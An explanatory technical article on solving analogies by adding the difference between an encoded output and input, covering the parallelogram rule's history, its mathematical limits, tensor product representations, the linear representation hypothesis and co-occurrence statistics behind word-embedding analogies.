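# Transformation vectors: solving analogies by adding the difference between an encoded output and an encoded input

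## The procedure and the terms it uses

A transformation vector is the difference between two lists of numbers that a neural network has computed, one for an input and one for the output that some rule makes from that input. Adding this difference to the list for a new input is used to apply the same rule to it, without anyone having to write the rule down. For example, the method can be used to predict what *woman* turns into if *man* turns into *king*, or to predict how a car would look after a turn, given two pictures of another car before and after the same turn. Researchers have tried it on words, images, puzzle grids and the behavior of cells.

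The procedure has four steps:

1. Encode. Run the example input, the example output and the new input (the query) through the network, which returns a vector for each.
2. Subtract. Take the vector of the example input away from the vector of the example output. What remains is the transformation vector.
3. Add. Add the transformation vector to the vector of the query.
4. Read out. Turn the sum into an answer, either by looking up the known item whose vector lies closest or by running the sum through a second network that builds an item from a vector.

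In the notation that Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*, used for images, this comes to

d = g(f(c) + f(b) − f(a))

Here a is the example input and b its output, which together make up the example pair; c is the query and d the answer. The function f is the encoder, so f(a) is the vector for a, and f(b) − f(a) is the transformation vector. The function g is the readout. For images g is usually a network that draws a picture. For words it is usually a search through a vocabulary V:

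d = the word w in V that maximizes cos(f(w), f(c) + f(b) − f(a))

where cos is the cosine similarity, defined below. If several example pairs show the same rule, one can average their differences before adding.

### Embeddings, encoders and cosine similarity

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines embeddings as vectors that represent the meanings of words and that a program learns from the contexts in which the words occur. Researchers now also use the term for vectors that represent images and other items. The latent space is the space of vectors into which a trained network maps its inputs, and an embedding is one point in it. Similar items should lie near each other. The dimension of the space is the number of entries in each vector. It is often in the hundreds, so a two-dimensional drawing of such a space is a simplification.

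An autoencoder consists of an encoder, a network that maps an item to its vector, and a decoder, a network that maps a vector back to an item. Training adjusts both together so that the decoder's output matches the encoder's input. The vector has far fewer numbers than the item, which forces the encoder to keep what matters most for rebuilding it. Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues (2023), who applied the method to puzzle grids in *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic*, compare the result to a zipped file. The autoencoder is not trained to solve analogies, so if the differences between vectors encode rules, they do so as a by-product of learning to rebuild items.

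A variational autoencoder's encoder maps each item to a probability distribution and randomly draws the item's vector from it, so the same item can receive a slightly different vector each time. Training also includes a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as these distributions depart from a simple reference distribution. This penalty helps the network learn general patterns rather than store each item separately.

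Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, point out that the original theory required the differences between vectors to match in both length and direction, whereas comparing two differences by cosine checks only direction.

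### A worked example

Suppose that a network has placed four words in a two-dimensional latent space. The coordinates are invented.

| Word | Vector | Cosine similarity to the computed vector (−1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| man | (2, 1) | 0.22 |
| king | (3, 4) | 0.63 |
| woman | (−2, 1) | 0.65 |
| queen | (−1, 5) | 0.999 |

The example pair is *man* and *king*, and the query is *woman*. The transformation vector is (3, 4) − (2, 1) = (1, 3). Adding it to the query gives (−2, 1) + (1, 3) = (−1, 4). No word has exactly this vector, so the readout returns the word whose vector is closest in direction, *queen*.

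If *queen* were at (−1, 4), the four points would form a parallelogram, with one side from *man* to *king* and the opposite side from *woman* to *queen*. For this reason, the claim that the vector of d equals c + b − a in the analogy "a is to b as c is to d" is called the parallelogram rule. The rule holds only roughly in this example. The difference between *queen* and *woman* is (1, 4), which is longer than the difference between *king* and *man*, (1, 3), but points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997.

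The order of subtraction determines the rule's direction. Output minus input gives the forward rule, here from commoner to monarch, while input minus output gives the inverse, (−1, −3). Adding the inverse to *queen* yields (−2, 2), and the nearest of the four words is *woman*. A sign error therefore produces the opposite transformation, and the result can look sensible even though it answers the wrong question.

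### Where the idea came from

The parallelogram rule began as a theory of how people solve analogies. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, proposed that concepts are points in a psychological space, and that "A is to B as C is to D" means A resembles B in the same way, and to the same degree, as C resembles D. The best answer to an analogy problem is then the option closest to the ideal point c + b − a. The closer an option is to that point, the more often people should choose it.

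To test this, they used a space from the psychologist Nancy Henley. She had asked people to rate every pair among 30 common mammals for dissimilarity on a scale from 0 to 10. A scaling program then arranged the mammals as points so that the distances between them matched the ratings as closely as possible. Three dimensions were enough for a reasonable fit, and they corresponded roughly to size, ferocity and humanness.

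In the first experiment, 35 students solved 30 problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to" chimpanzee, cow, rabbit or sheep. The animals in the problems were drawn at random, but the four options were at graded distances from the ideal point. The students ranked all four options. The one nearest the ideal point received 70.9% of first choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the farthest received under 5%. Rumelhart and Abrahamson also fitted a stricter rule, in which the chance of choosing an option falls exponentially with its distance from the ideal point. The predicted and observed numbers of students choosing each option correlated at 0.93.

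That result leaves room for a simpler explanation, since a student who just picked an animal resembling the third term might often land near the ideal point too. The second experiment is a better test because it used twelve pairs of problems with different animals but nearly the same ideal point. One pair, for instance, was "gorilla is to deer as bear is to what" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what". If only the ideal point and the options matter, students given the same options should spread their answers the same way on both problems. They roughly did in most comparisons, but the overall differences were larger than expected by chance (a chi-square of 109.7 on 60 degrees of freedom), and one comparison contributed 25.7 of that total. Rumelhart and Abrahamson concluded that the theory held to a first approximation, which seems fair. The exponential rule also needed a different steepness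 in the two experiments, 2.9 in the first and about 1.7 in the second, so distance alone did not determine the choice probabilities.

The third experiment used analogies to teach students about invented animals. Rumelhart and Abrahamson chose three empty places in the animal space and named them BOF, DAX and ZUK. Twenty-five students learned what these animals were only by guessing at problems like "sheep is to cat as BOF is to what" and then seeing the correct ranking. Afterwards they rated how much each invented animal differed from the 30 real ones. The ratings correlated with distance in the space at 0.95 for BOF, 0.90 for DAX and 0.92 for ZUK, within the range for real animals (0.86 to 0.98). When asked to describe a BOF, which lay between elephant and camel, several students described something large and camel-like.

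Rumelhart and Abrahamson thought the model suited sets of concepts that differ by degrees along shared dimensions, as mammals do, but did not cover analogy in general. They reported similar results for colors. They considered hierarchies a problem, asking where the word *animal* would go in a space of animals.

Decades later, *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) applied the rule to a better space, the word vectors that a neural network had learned from text, and used it to answer questions about grammar and meaning. The coordinates no longer depended on people's ratings, and the vocabulary grew from 30 animals to about 82,000 words. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) did arithmetic on the vectors from which a network generates pictures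 of faces, without using an encoder. The same year, Reed and colleagues trained an encoder and decoder specifically to complete image analogies.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often conflate three claims about the method, none of which guarantees either of the others. The claims are that the differences are parallel, that the arithmetic returns the right answer, and that the system reasons by analogy.

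One can test whether the differences are parallel by comparing f(b) − f(a) with f(d) − f(c) directly in the latent space, without a readout. Whether the arithmetic returns the right answer also depends on the length of the transformation vector, the other items nearby, and the search rules, which in standard word tests exclude the three input words as answers.

The invented coordinates show how a right answer can arise without parallel differences. Suppose another example pair had produced the transformation vector (−4, 1), which is at right angles to the true difference between *queen* and *woman*. Adding it to *woman* gives (−6, 2). With *woman* excluded, the nearest word is still *queen*, because *queen* was already close to *woman*. The query-only baseline, which is the answer from the query's vector with nothing added, is also *queen*. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies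 minus analogy test*, describe the same problem with real words. Adding the difference between Paris and France to China may return Beijing just because Beijing is near China.

One set of word vectors can also have more reliably parallel differences than another and still solve fewer analogies. Fournier and colleagues scored several sets on how reliably the differences within correctly matched pairs are more parallel than those within shuffled pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On grammatical endings such as plurals, a set named Numberbatch scored 0.92 and word2vec 0.85. On the standard analogy test, however, Numberbatch answered 36% of such items correctly and word2vec 69%.

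Neither measurement is enough to support the claim about reasoning. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) lists the processes that cognitive scientists usually include in analogical reasoning. A reasoner retrieves a useful comparison from memory, maps the parts of one system onto the parts of the other (planet to electron, sun to nucleus), adjusts how it represents either system to improve the match, abstracts what they share, and encodes the result for later use. Mapping is the central process. In the vector procedure, the person who sets the problem chooses the example pair and decides which item goes in which slot of the formula, so retrieval and most of the mapping are done before the arithmetic starts. Some test items also require very little reasoning. As Petersen and colleagues note, anyone who sees *try* become *trying* can turn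 the made-up verb *zoop* into *zooping* without knowing what it means.

Several proponents of the arithmetic have been careful not to claim that it describes how people solve analogies. Rumelhart and Abrahamson said only that whatever people do seems to be "isomorphic" to the parallelogram rule, meaning that it gives the same answers, and Reed and colleagues took no position on how humans do it. More recent evidence supports that caution. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people rate analogies that other people and six language models had completed. Completions that came closer to a parallelogram, measured in a separate set of word vectors, tended to get better ratings (a standardized coefficient of 0.19). The link was much weaker when closeness was measured in the internal vectors of four of the language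 models, at 0.09 for one model and about 0.04 or less for the other three. So the parallelogram is a fair guide to which analogies people find good, but there is little sign that the models arrive at their answers by completing one.

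## What must be true of the latent space

Let T be a rule that turns each input x into an output T(x), and let f be the encoder, as before. The computed vector is exactly right for every query if and only if

f(T(x)) = f(x) + v for every x, with the same v each time.

Every example pair then yields the same transformation vector, and any two pairs form the corners of a parallelogram. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) uses this equation to define a linear analogy over a particular set of ordered pairs, so the equation only has to hold for pairs in that set. A gender vector, for example, has to take *king* to *queen* and *uncle* to *aunt*, but it doesn't have to give a meaningful result for *table*.

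### Four consequences of the exact condition

Assume that f gives different items different vectors, since otherwise no readout could tell them apart. Four things follow.

1. T cannot send two inputs to the same output. If T(x) = T(y), then f(x) + v = f(y) + v, so f(x) = f(y) and x = y. The rule from a city to its state fails, because Los Angeles and San Diego both lead to California.
2. T cannot lead back to its starting point. If applying T k times to x returns x, then f(x) = f(x) + kv, so v = 0 and T changes nothing at all. Opposites fail with k = 2 (*hot*, *cold*, *hot*) and quarter turns of a picture with k = 4.
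3. T changes either every input or none. If T(x) = x for even one x, then v = 0. This excludes conditional rules, such as "if the grid contains red cells, turn them blue", which leave some grids alone. It also excludes sorting, because sorting an already sorted list changes nothing.
4. Any two rules that satisfy the condition in the same space commute, meaning that their order makes no difference. If S has the vector u and T has the vector v, both orders lead to f(x) + u + v, so S(T(x)) = T(S(x)). Adding one to a number and doubling it cannot both satisfy the condition, because 3 becomes 8 in one order and 7 in the other.

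Adding one is a constant shift in the latent space if the encoder places positive numbers along a line at their ordinary values, and doubling is a constant shift if it places them at their logarithms. Neither placement makes both rules constant shifts, so a latent space can be called suitable for vector arithmetic only with respect to particular rules.

None of the proofs depends on the number of dimensions or on how the encoder learned its vectors, so a bigger network or more training does not remove the limits. TransE, a program for knowledge graphs (databases of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France"), is an example. It learns a vector h for the first item of each fact, r for the relation and t for the last item, and is trained to make h + r = t. Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function*, collect earlier proofs that TransE cannot properly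 represent symmetric relations, many-to-one relations, or relations that hold between some items and themselves but not others. These are the first three consequences, and they hold even though TransE is trained on the equation itself.

A single vector can sometimes represent a rule for a restricted set of inputs even if it can't do so for all inputs. "Opposite" fails as a rule for all adjectives because it takes *hot* to *cold* and *cold* back to *hot*. There is no such cycle if the rule takes *hot* to *cold* and *tall* to *short* but is never applied to *cold* or *short*. Swapping the gender of any word also creates cycles, which a rule that only takes male words to female words avoids. Similarly, if a list has only one city per state, no two cities in it share an output. A test set that lists its pairs in one direction can therefore show parallel differences for a relation that would fail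 as a general rule.

### How practice escapes the limits

The procedure often works for rules that violate the condition, because in practice at least one part of it is looser than the equation.

The computed vector only needs to land near the right item's vector. A nearest-neighbor search by Euclidean distance is certain to return the right item if the computed vector misses it by less than half the distance from that item to its closest neighbor. The same transformation vector can therefore take different cities in California to *California*, provided that the cities' vectors lie close together compared with the gaps between states. It can't take a state to several cities, because adding one vector to a state's vector gives one point and so at most one city.

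When a rule is symmetric, this tolerance also makes a word count as its own answer. Suppose that an answer is correct if it lies within a distance γ of the computed vector, and that h and t are opposites. Then h + r − t and t + r − h both have length at most γ. Writing u for h − t, the squares of the two lengths add up to 2‖u‖² + 2‖r‖², so ‖u‖² + ‖r‖² is at most γ². Since h and t are different, γ must be larger than the length of r. Nayyeri and colleagues derive the same requirement for the case in which both distances equal γ exactly. But then h + r also lies within γ of h, so *hot* counts as its own opposite. This doesn't show up in a search that excludes the query, since *cold* may well be the nearest word left.

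A second way to avoid the contradiction is to encode inputs and outputs differently, so that the condition becomes f_out(T(x)) = f_in(x) + v. Cycles and unchanged inputs are then possible, because an item has one vector as an input and another as an output. But the equation becomes much weaker as evidence, since for any one-to-one rule one can define f_out to make it hold exactly. A good fit is then evidence only on pairs that weren't used to fit the encoders, or when several rules share the same encoders.

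Nayyeri and colleagues propose a restrained version called TransComplEx. Each item has one vector of complex numbers, whose imaginary parts change sign when the item is the output. If *hot* is 1 + 2i and r is i, their sum is 1 + 3i, so *cold* must be 1 − 3i, the same number with the sign of its imaginary part changed. The same nonzero r also takes *cold* to *hot*, because *cold* plus r is 1 − 2i, which is *hot* with its sign changed in the same way.

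Other knowledge-graph models project both items into a space specific to the relation before adding r. Adding r can then take two cities to the same state if the cities differ only in what the projection discards. But discarding information causes a problem when a relation holds between an item and itself. In that case r must be zero, so the relation holds between any two items with the same projection. The modeled relation is therefore symmetric and transitive, even if the real one is not.

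A third solution is to rely on the decoder. It only has to satisfy g(f(x) + v) = T(x), and it can map a whole region of the space to one output, so the sum need not equal the encoding of T(x). One can also decode after each step and encode the result again, so that the next step starts from an actual embedding and errors don't build up. In principle, four quarter turns can then return the original input. But the more the decoder corrects, the less we can infer from its correct outputs about whether the differences in the latent space are parallel.

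Finally, the added vector can depend on the query. The simplest version replaces the addition by a matrix A and a constant vector b:

f(T(x)) = A f(x) + b

The vector added to f(x) is then (A − I) f(x) + b, where I is the identity matrix, and it varies with x unless A = I. *Rotate King to get Queen* (2019) compares three ways to model word relations: adding a vector, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths), and multiplying by any invertible matrix. Applying a 90-degree rotation four times, or a reflection twice, returns a vector to its start. The order in which two matrices are applied can also change the result. If A is not invertible, the rule can map different encodings to the same point.

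The extra freedom requires more examples. In a space of 300 dimensions, v has 300 unknown entries, and one example pair determines them all. The matrix A has 90,000, and each pair supplies only 300 equations, so fitting an unrestricted A takes at least 300 pairs. As an intermediate option, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Knowlege Graph Embedding by Flexible Translation*, keep the addition but let its magnitude vary. Reed and colleagues, whose additive method did poorly on rotated images, offer another, training a network to compute the added vector from both the example pair and the query.

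### Tensor product representations

The exact condition holds for an important class of rules if an item has parts and the encoder adds up one contribution from each part. If the encoder simply added a vector for each digit in a three-digit sequence, it would lose the order, because 2 1 7 and 7 1 2 would get the same sum. A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s, preserves the order by binding each digit to its position before adding.

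Let c₂ be the content vector for the digit 2, and p₁ the vector for the first position. Their tensor product, c₂ ⊗ p₁, is the table of numbers obtained by multiplying every entry of c₂ by every entry of p₁. For example, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) is a table with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The representation of a sequence is the sum of its tables:

f(2 1 7) = c₂ ⊗ p₁ + c₁ ⊗ p₂ + c₇ ⊗ p₃

If the position vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), one can recover each digit from the sum. For every position, there is then a vector whose dot product is 1 with that position's vector and 0 with the others. Multiplying the summed table by this vector leaves only the content at that position.

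Now change the second digit from 1 to 5. The first and third terms are the same before and after, so they cancel:

f(2 5 7) − f(2 1 7) = (c₅ − c₁) ⊗ p₂

The right-hand side does not depend on the 2 or the 7. The same calculation for 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 gives the same result, so this vector is correct for every sequence with a 1 in second place.

The rule "make the second digit 5, whatever it was" has no constant vector, since the difference depends on the old digit. The first consequence already excludes this rule, because the rule sends 2 1 7 and 2 4 7 to the same output. If we add the vector from an example that changes the second digit from 1 to 5 to a sequence with a 4 in second place, the content there becomes c₄ + c₅ − c₁, which in general is not the vector of any digit. If the content vectors are evenly spaced along a line, the result is c₈, and the vector means "add four". So the same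 example pair can transfer a different rule depending on how the network arranges the digits.

Reversing the sequence behaves quite differently:

f(7 1 2) − f(2 1 7) = (c₇ − c₂) ⊗ (p₁ − p₃)

Here the difference depends on the first and last digits of the query. For 3 1 0 it is (c₀ − c₃) ⊗ (p₁ − p₃), for 7 1 2 it is (c₂ − c₇) ⊗ (p₁ − p₃), the negative of the difference above, and for 2 1 2 it is zero. This agrees with the second and third consequences, since reversing twice restores the sequence and some sequences read the same both ways. A matrix that exchanges p₁ and p₃ reverses every sequence correctly, so the rule has a simple form in this space, though not as the addition of a fixed vector.

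### Do trained networks encode their inputs this way?

The cancellation can work even if a network's vectors are not themselves tables of products. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) test a more general form, in which a network's vector equals W times the summed table, written out as one long vector, plus a constant b. Subtracting one such vector from another cancels b, and multiplying by W keeps equal differences equal.

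They first trained small recurrent networks to read six tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 20, and write them out in either the original or the reverse order. For each of these two tasks, they trained a plain RNN, a GRU and an LSTM, which all read one token at a time. All six networks reached perfect accuracy on sequences they had not seen. Each network's embedding was its encoder's final hidden state, the vector the encoder holds after reading the whole input.

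Zhang and McCoy built 1,000 analogies for each network, such as "9 3 7 8 10 4 is to 9 3 0 8 10 4 as 2 1 7 5 10 5 is to 2 1 0 5 10 5". The rule in this analogy changes the third token from 7 to 0, and other rules change two or three positions at once. The query always had the same tokens as the example input in the positions to be changed, as the cancellation requires. Reversal was only a task for the decoder, and no analogy used it as the rule to transfer.

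The right answer had the highest cosine similarity to the computed vector in 99.2% of cases. Unlike the standard word tests, this one did not exclude the inputs from the search. That makes the result much more convincing, because the query differs from the answer by only one to three tokens, and the search would have returned the query if the transformation vector had changed it too little. But the candidates were only the sequences that occurred in the analogies, at most about 4,000 for each network out of 64 million possible ones. This made the test easier, because few other candidates were close to the answer.

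To find out whether bindings explain these results, Zhang and McCoy fitted a second model, a Tensor Product Encoder, to each network. The encoder receives only the tokens and their positions, and learns content vectors, position vectors, W and b to predict the network's hidden state. The predictions accounted for 94% of the variance on average, and the original decoder produced the correct output 99.97% of the time when given predicted states instead of real ones. For one of the reversing networks, the predictions captured only 83% of the variance, but the decoder got every test sequence right, which shows that a decoder can tolerate considerable error in the hidden state. Transformation vectors computed from the fitted bindings solved the analogies at least as well as vectors computed from example pairs.

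The second set of experiments used sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Zhang and McCoy took embeddings from three embedding models (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B). They also used three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), taking the final-layer hidden state at the sentence's final period. The bindings accounted for 90% to 94% of the variance in the embedding models but only 64% to 74% in the language models.

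In ModernBERT, the difference vectors for replacing one subject with another had a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 across analogous pairs. This corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees, so they are close to parallel but don't meet the exact condition. The difference vectors predicted from the bindings matched the real ones somewhat better, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

Analogies would also succeed if a network learned an unrelated vector for every combination of token and position (120 of them for the six-token sequences) and added up the six that apply, because the unchanged parts would still cancel. Their success therefore does not by itself favor tensor products. A further experiment distinguishes the two possibilities better. Zhang and McCoy withheld one token at each position (the token 2 never came first, for example), fitted new Tensor Product Encoders, and tested them on sequences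 with the missing combinations. A list of unrelated vectors would have no entry for these. Given the predicted states, the decoders still produced the right output 94% of the time on average. The plain RNNs scored 100%, and the weakest case, a GRU that copied its input, scored 82%. This is good evidence that the networks largely reuse the same content vector for a token in different positions.

All of this concerns replacing parts within a fixed frame, at positions the researchers specified in advance. It gives no reason to expect a constant vector for rules that rearrange the parts or depend on what the parts are.

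### The linear representation hypothesis

People who do arithmetic on a network's vectors often appeal to the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper that described networks as representing features of their input by directions in the latent space. The survey counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

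The linear representation hypothesis combines several claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three that matter here. The first is that a relation corresponds to a nearly constant difference between vectors, which is the approximate form of the exact condition. The second is that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can recover a feature. The third is that a vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

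The third claim implies the first for some rules. If a rule always switches one feature off and another on, by the same amounts, and leaves the rest unchanged, the difference between the encoded output and the encoded input is constant. Zhang and McCoy regard tensor products as a more structured version of the third claim, since each feature consists of a content and a position.

Two invented examples show that the second claim is independent of the first. In the first example, the inputs are at 0 and 2 on a line and their outputs are at 1 and 3. The difference is always 1, but no threshold separates inputs from outputs. In the second, the inputs are at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and their outputs are at (1, 5) and (1, −3). The first coordinate separates inputs from outputs perfectly, but the differences are (1, 5) and (1, −4), which point in nearly opposite directions. A successful probe therefore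 doesn't guarantee that a transformation vector will work.

Even the versions of the hypothesis that concern pairs are looser than the exact condition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from word pairs that differ in one concept, such as *king* and *queen*. In Lee and colleagues' summary, one of its three formulations requires the pairs to share a subspace, another requires that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third requires that adding a vector can change it. Differences that share a subspace can vary in length, which the exact condition does not allow. The third formulation concerns the model's output, so the sum need not equal the embedding of any particular word.

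Some features do not come from rules. Lee and colleagues mention a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its strength makes the model write about the bridge, but there is no natural set of inputs and outputs whose differences would give this direction.

The rule "the next day" returns to the same day of the week after seven steps, so by the second consequence no constant vector can represent it exactly. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. On a circle, moving to the next day is a rotation, so the vector to add is different for each day. This arrangement contradicts the strong version of the hypothesis, which requires a single direction for every feature. Yao and colleagues point out that it is compatible with a broader version, in which a feature may occupy a plane. A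 rule can therefore lack a transformation vector even if the broader version is true.

Under special conditions, if features can be read linearly, the differences must be parallel. In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, Quigley (2026) considers four people who differ in whether they write and whether they are published, with one person for each combination. Suppose that one linear formula gives exactly 1 for every writer and 0 for everyone else, that another does the same for being published, and that the space has no more dimensions than these formulas need. The two features then determine each person's vector, so the four vectors form a parallelogram and the step from unpublished to published is the same for writers and nonwriters. Quigley proves the corresponding result for any number of yes-or-no features, provided that every combination occurs. If the space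 has extra dimensions, as in the example with (1, 5) and (1, −4), the differences can point in different directions.

Real word vectors do not meet Quigley's conditions. He tested 300-dimensional word2vec and GloVe vectors on properties that people list for everyday concepts and on categories from the WordNet database. He measured the error of the best linear formula on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant guess. The median error was between 0.51 and 0.89, depending on the vectors and the word list, and even the best-predicted property had an error of 0.25. Approximate classification was much easier. Given one word with a property and one without, a linear classifier typically scored the word with the property higher about 95% of the time. Quigley attributes the approximate parallelograms in such embeddings to the training objective and the statistics of which words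 occur together, since the exact readouts that would force a parallelogram are absent.

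## Why embeddings learned from text contain parallel differences

Word vectors form rough parallelograms even though they aren't trained to solve analogies. Word2vec, the program that made them popular, learns which words appear near each other in a text, and GloVe, from 2014, fits its vectors to counts of how often words do so. Most explanations start from the idea that the parallel differences already exist in the statistics of the text, and that training compresses those statistics into vectors.

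### Co-occurrence counts and pointwise mutual information

Two words co-occur when one of them appears in a window around the other, for example within ten words to either side. Let P(w, χ) be the share of all co-occurring pairs that consist of the target word w and the context word χ, and let P(w) and P(χ) be the shares of pairs that contain each word in its role. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

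PMI(w, χ) = log [P(w, χ) / (P(w) P(χ))] = log [P(χ | w) / P(χ)]

where P(χ | w) is the probability that a word in the window around w is χ. PMI is 0 if the words co-occur as often as chance would have it, positive if they do so more often, and negative if they do so less often. With a row for each target word and a column for each context word, the values form a large matrix.

Word2vec, in its usual version, gives each word two vectors, one for its role as a target and one for its role as a context. Training raises the dot product of the two vectors for every pair observed in the text. For each observed pair it also draws k random pairs and lowers their dot products. If x is the dot product for one particular pair, that pair contributes

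−P(w, χ) log σ(x) − k P(w) P(χ) log σ(−x), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Setting the derivative to zero gives eˣ = P(w, χ) / (k P(w) P(χ)), and so x = PMI(w, χ) − log k. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published this result in 2014. It means that word2vec approximately factorizes the PMI matrix: it looks for two smaller matrices, the target vectors and the context vectors, whose product is PMI minus a constant. GloVe's best solution has the dot product equal to log P(w, χ) minus a separate number for each of the two words, plus a constant. If these numbers are log P(w) and log P(χ), this is PMI again up to a constant, but GloVe can also choose others.

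The factorization can only be approximate, because vectors with a few hundred entries cannot reproduce a matrix with thousands of independent rows. Which approximation one picks makes a large difference. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, compared several on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The closest approximation to PMI by least squares solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec. The trouble is that PMI goes to minus infinity as a pair becomes rarer, so least squares spends most of its capacity on words that hardly ever meet. They got 66.3% by factorizing a different matrix, with the entries

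(P(w, χ) − P(w) P(χ)) / ½(P(w, χ) + P(w) P(χ))

These are close to PMI when a pair co-occurs about as often as chance predicts, but always lie between −2 and 2.

### From equal ratios to a parallelogram

Suppose a language has only four context words, and a text yields the following invented counts. The PMI, in base-2 logarithms, is in brackets.

| Target word | he | she | throne | shop | Total |
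|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 400 (0.64) | 100 (−1.28) | 100 (−0.48) | 400 (0.15) | 1,000 |
| king | 80 (0.64) | 20 (−1.28) | 80 (1.52) | 20 (−1.85) | 200 |
| woman | 100 (−1.36) | 400 (0.72) | 100 (−0.48) | 400 (0.15) | 1,000 |
| queen | 10 (−1.36) | 40 (0.72) | 40 (1.52) | 10 (−1.85) | 100 |

*Throne* makes up 40% of the words around *king* and 10% of those around *man*, a ratio of 4. The ratio is also 4 for *queen* and *woman*, although *queen* is half as common as *king*. The ratio for *shop* is ¼ for both pairs, and the ratios for *he* and *she* are 1. Subtracting the row of PMI values for *man* from the row for *king* gives the logarithms of these ratios, (0, 0, 2, −2), and subtracting *woman* from *queen* gives the same list. The four rows therefore form an exact parallelogram. The overall frequency of each context word doesn't affect these differences because P(χ) cancels.

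The general condition is that, for every context word χ,

P(χ | king) / P(χ | man) = P(χ | queen) / P(χ | woman)

Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues, who created GloVe, proposed in 2014 that a word's probability of appearing near *king*, divided by its probability of appearing near *queen*, should roughly equal the same ratio for *man* and *woman*. Both ratios should be near 1 for a word like *food*, above 1 for *he* and below 1 for *dress*.

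To get from the rows to the much shorter embeddings, write c(χ) for the context vector of χ and assume for now that the factorization is exact. The dot product of f(king) − f(man) with c(χ) is then the logarithm of the left-hand ratio, since log k cancels, and the dot product of f(queen) − f(woman) with c(χ) is the logarithm of the right-hand one. If the two are equal for every χ, the vector

f(king) − f(man) − f(queen) + f(woman)

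has a dot product of 0 with every context vector. As long as the context vectors do not all lie in a smaller subspace, only the zero vector has this property, so the two differences are equal.

Neither assumption is exactly true. Real ratios match only roughly, partly because words have several meanings (*queen* is also a chess piece and a rock band). The factorization is also inexact. When Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) fitted vectors to PMI in *RAND-WALK*, the average error was 17%. Comparing candidates for an analogy involves six dot products, each with its own error, and the best candidate usually beats the second best by less than the error. With errors this large, one would expect the arithmetic to fail most of the time, so a theory has to explain why they affect the results so little.

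### Four accounts and their premises

Arora and colleagues describe the writing of a text as a slow random walk. At each step a discourse vector, which represents what the text is currently about, moves a little, and the text gains a word w with a probability proportional to exp(c · v), where c is the discourse vector and v the vector of w. Their main premise is that word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they point in all directions about equally. They then prove that, up to small errors,

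log P(w, w′) = ‖v + v′‖² / 2d − 2 log Z and log P(w) = ‖v‖² / 2d − log Z

where d is the number of dimensions and Z a constant. Subtracting the logarithms of the two single probabilities from that of the joint one leaves PMI(w, w′) = v · v′ / d. So in this model the dot products follow PMI even in a space of few dimensions, which the earlier result about word2vec could not show.

Having few dimensions also helps to reduce the errors. Each context word supplies one noisy equation for the difference between two word vectors, and there are far more context words than unknown entries. Solving for the difference is like fitting a line through thousands of scattered points, where most of the scatter averages out. With d dimensions and n words, the relative error shrinks by a factor of about √(d/n). For 300 dimensions and the 68,430 words that Arora and colleagues used, this factor is roughly 0.07.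 They still assume the ratio condition, but they prove that a noisy version of it is enough.

Critics have mostly objected to the isotropy assumption. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object that it would give the PMI matrix d equal eigenvalues, while the real eigenvalues vary widely. In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) object instead to using one vector per word. A matrix of dot products within a single set of vectors cannot have negative eigenvalues, but the PMI matrix of a typical corpus does.

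Arora and colleagues had anticipated part of the first objection. They show that the noise argument needs only weaker properties, which can be checked on trained vectors and still allow words to form clusters. One of these properties is that the vectors don't vary much less along any one direction than they do on average. In their own vectors, the smallest variation along any direction was about a tenth of the average, which passes this weaker test but is not strictly isotropic. The second objection may matter little in practice. Karkada and colleagues found that 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of their bounded matrix were not negative, and an embedding with 200 dimensions uses only the largest.

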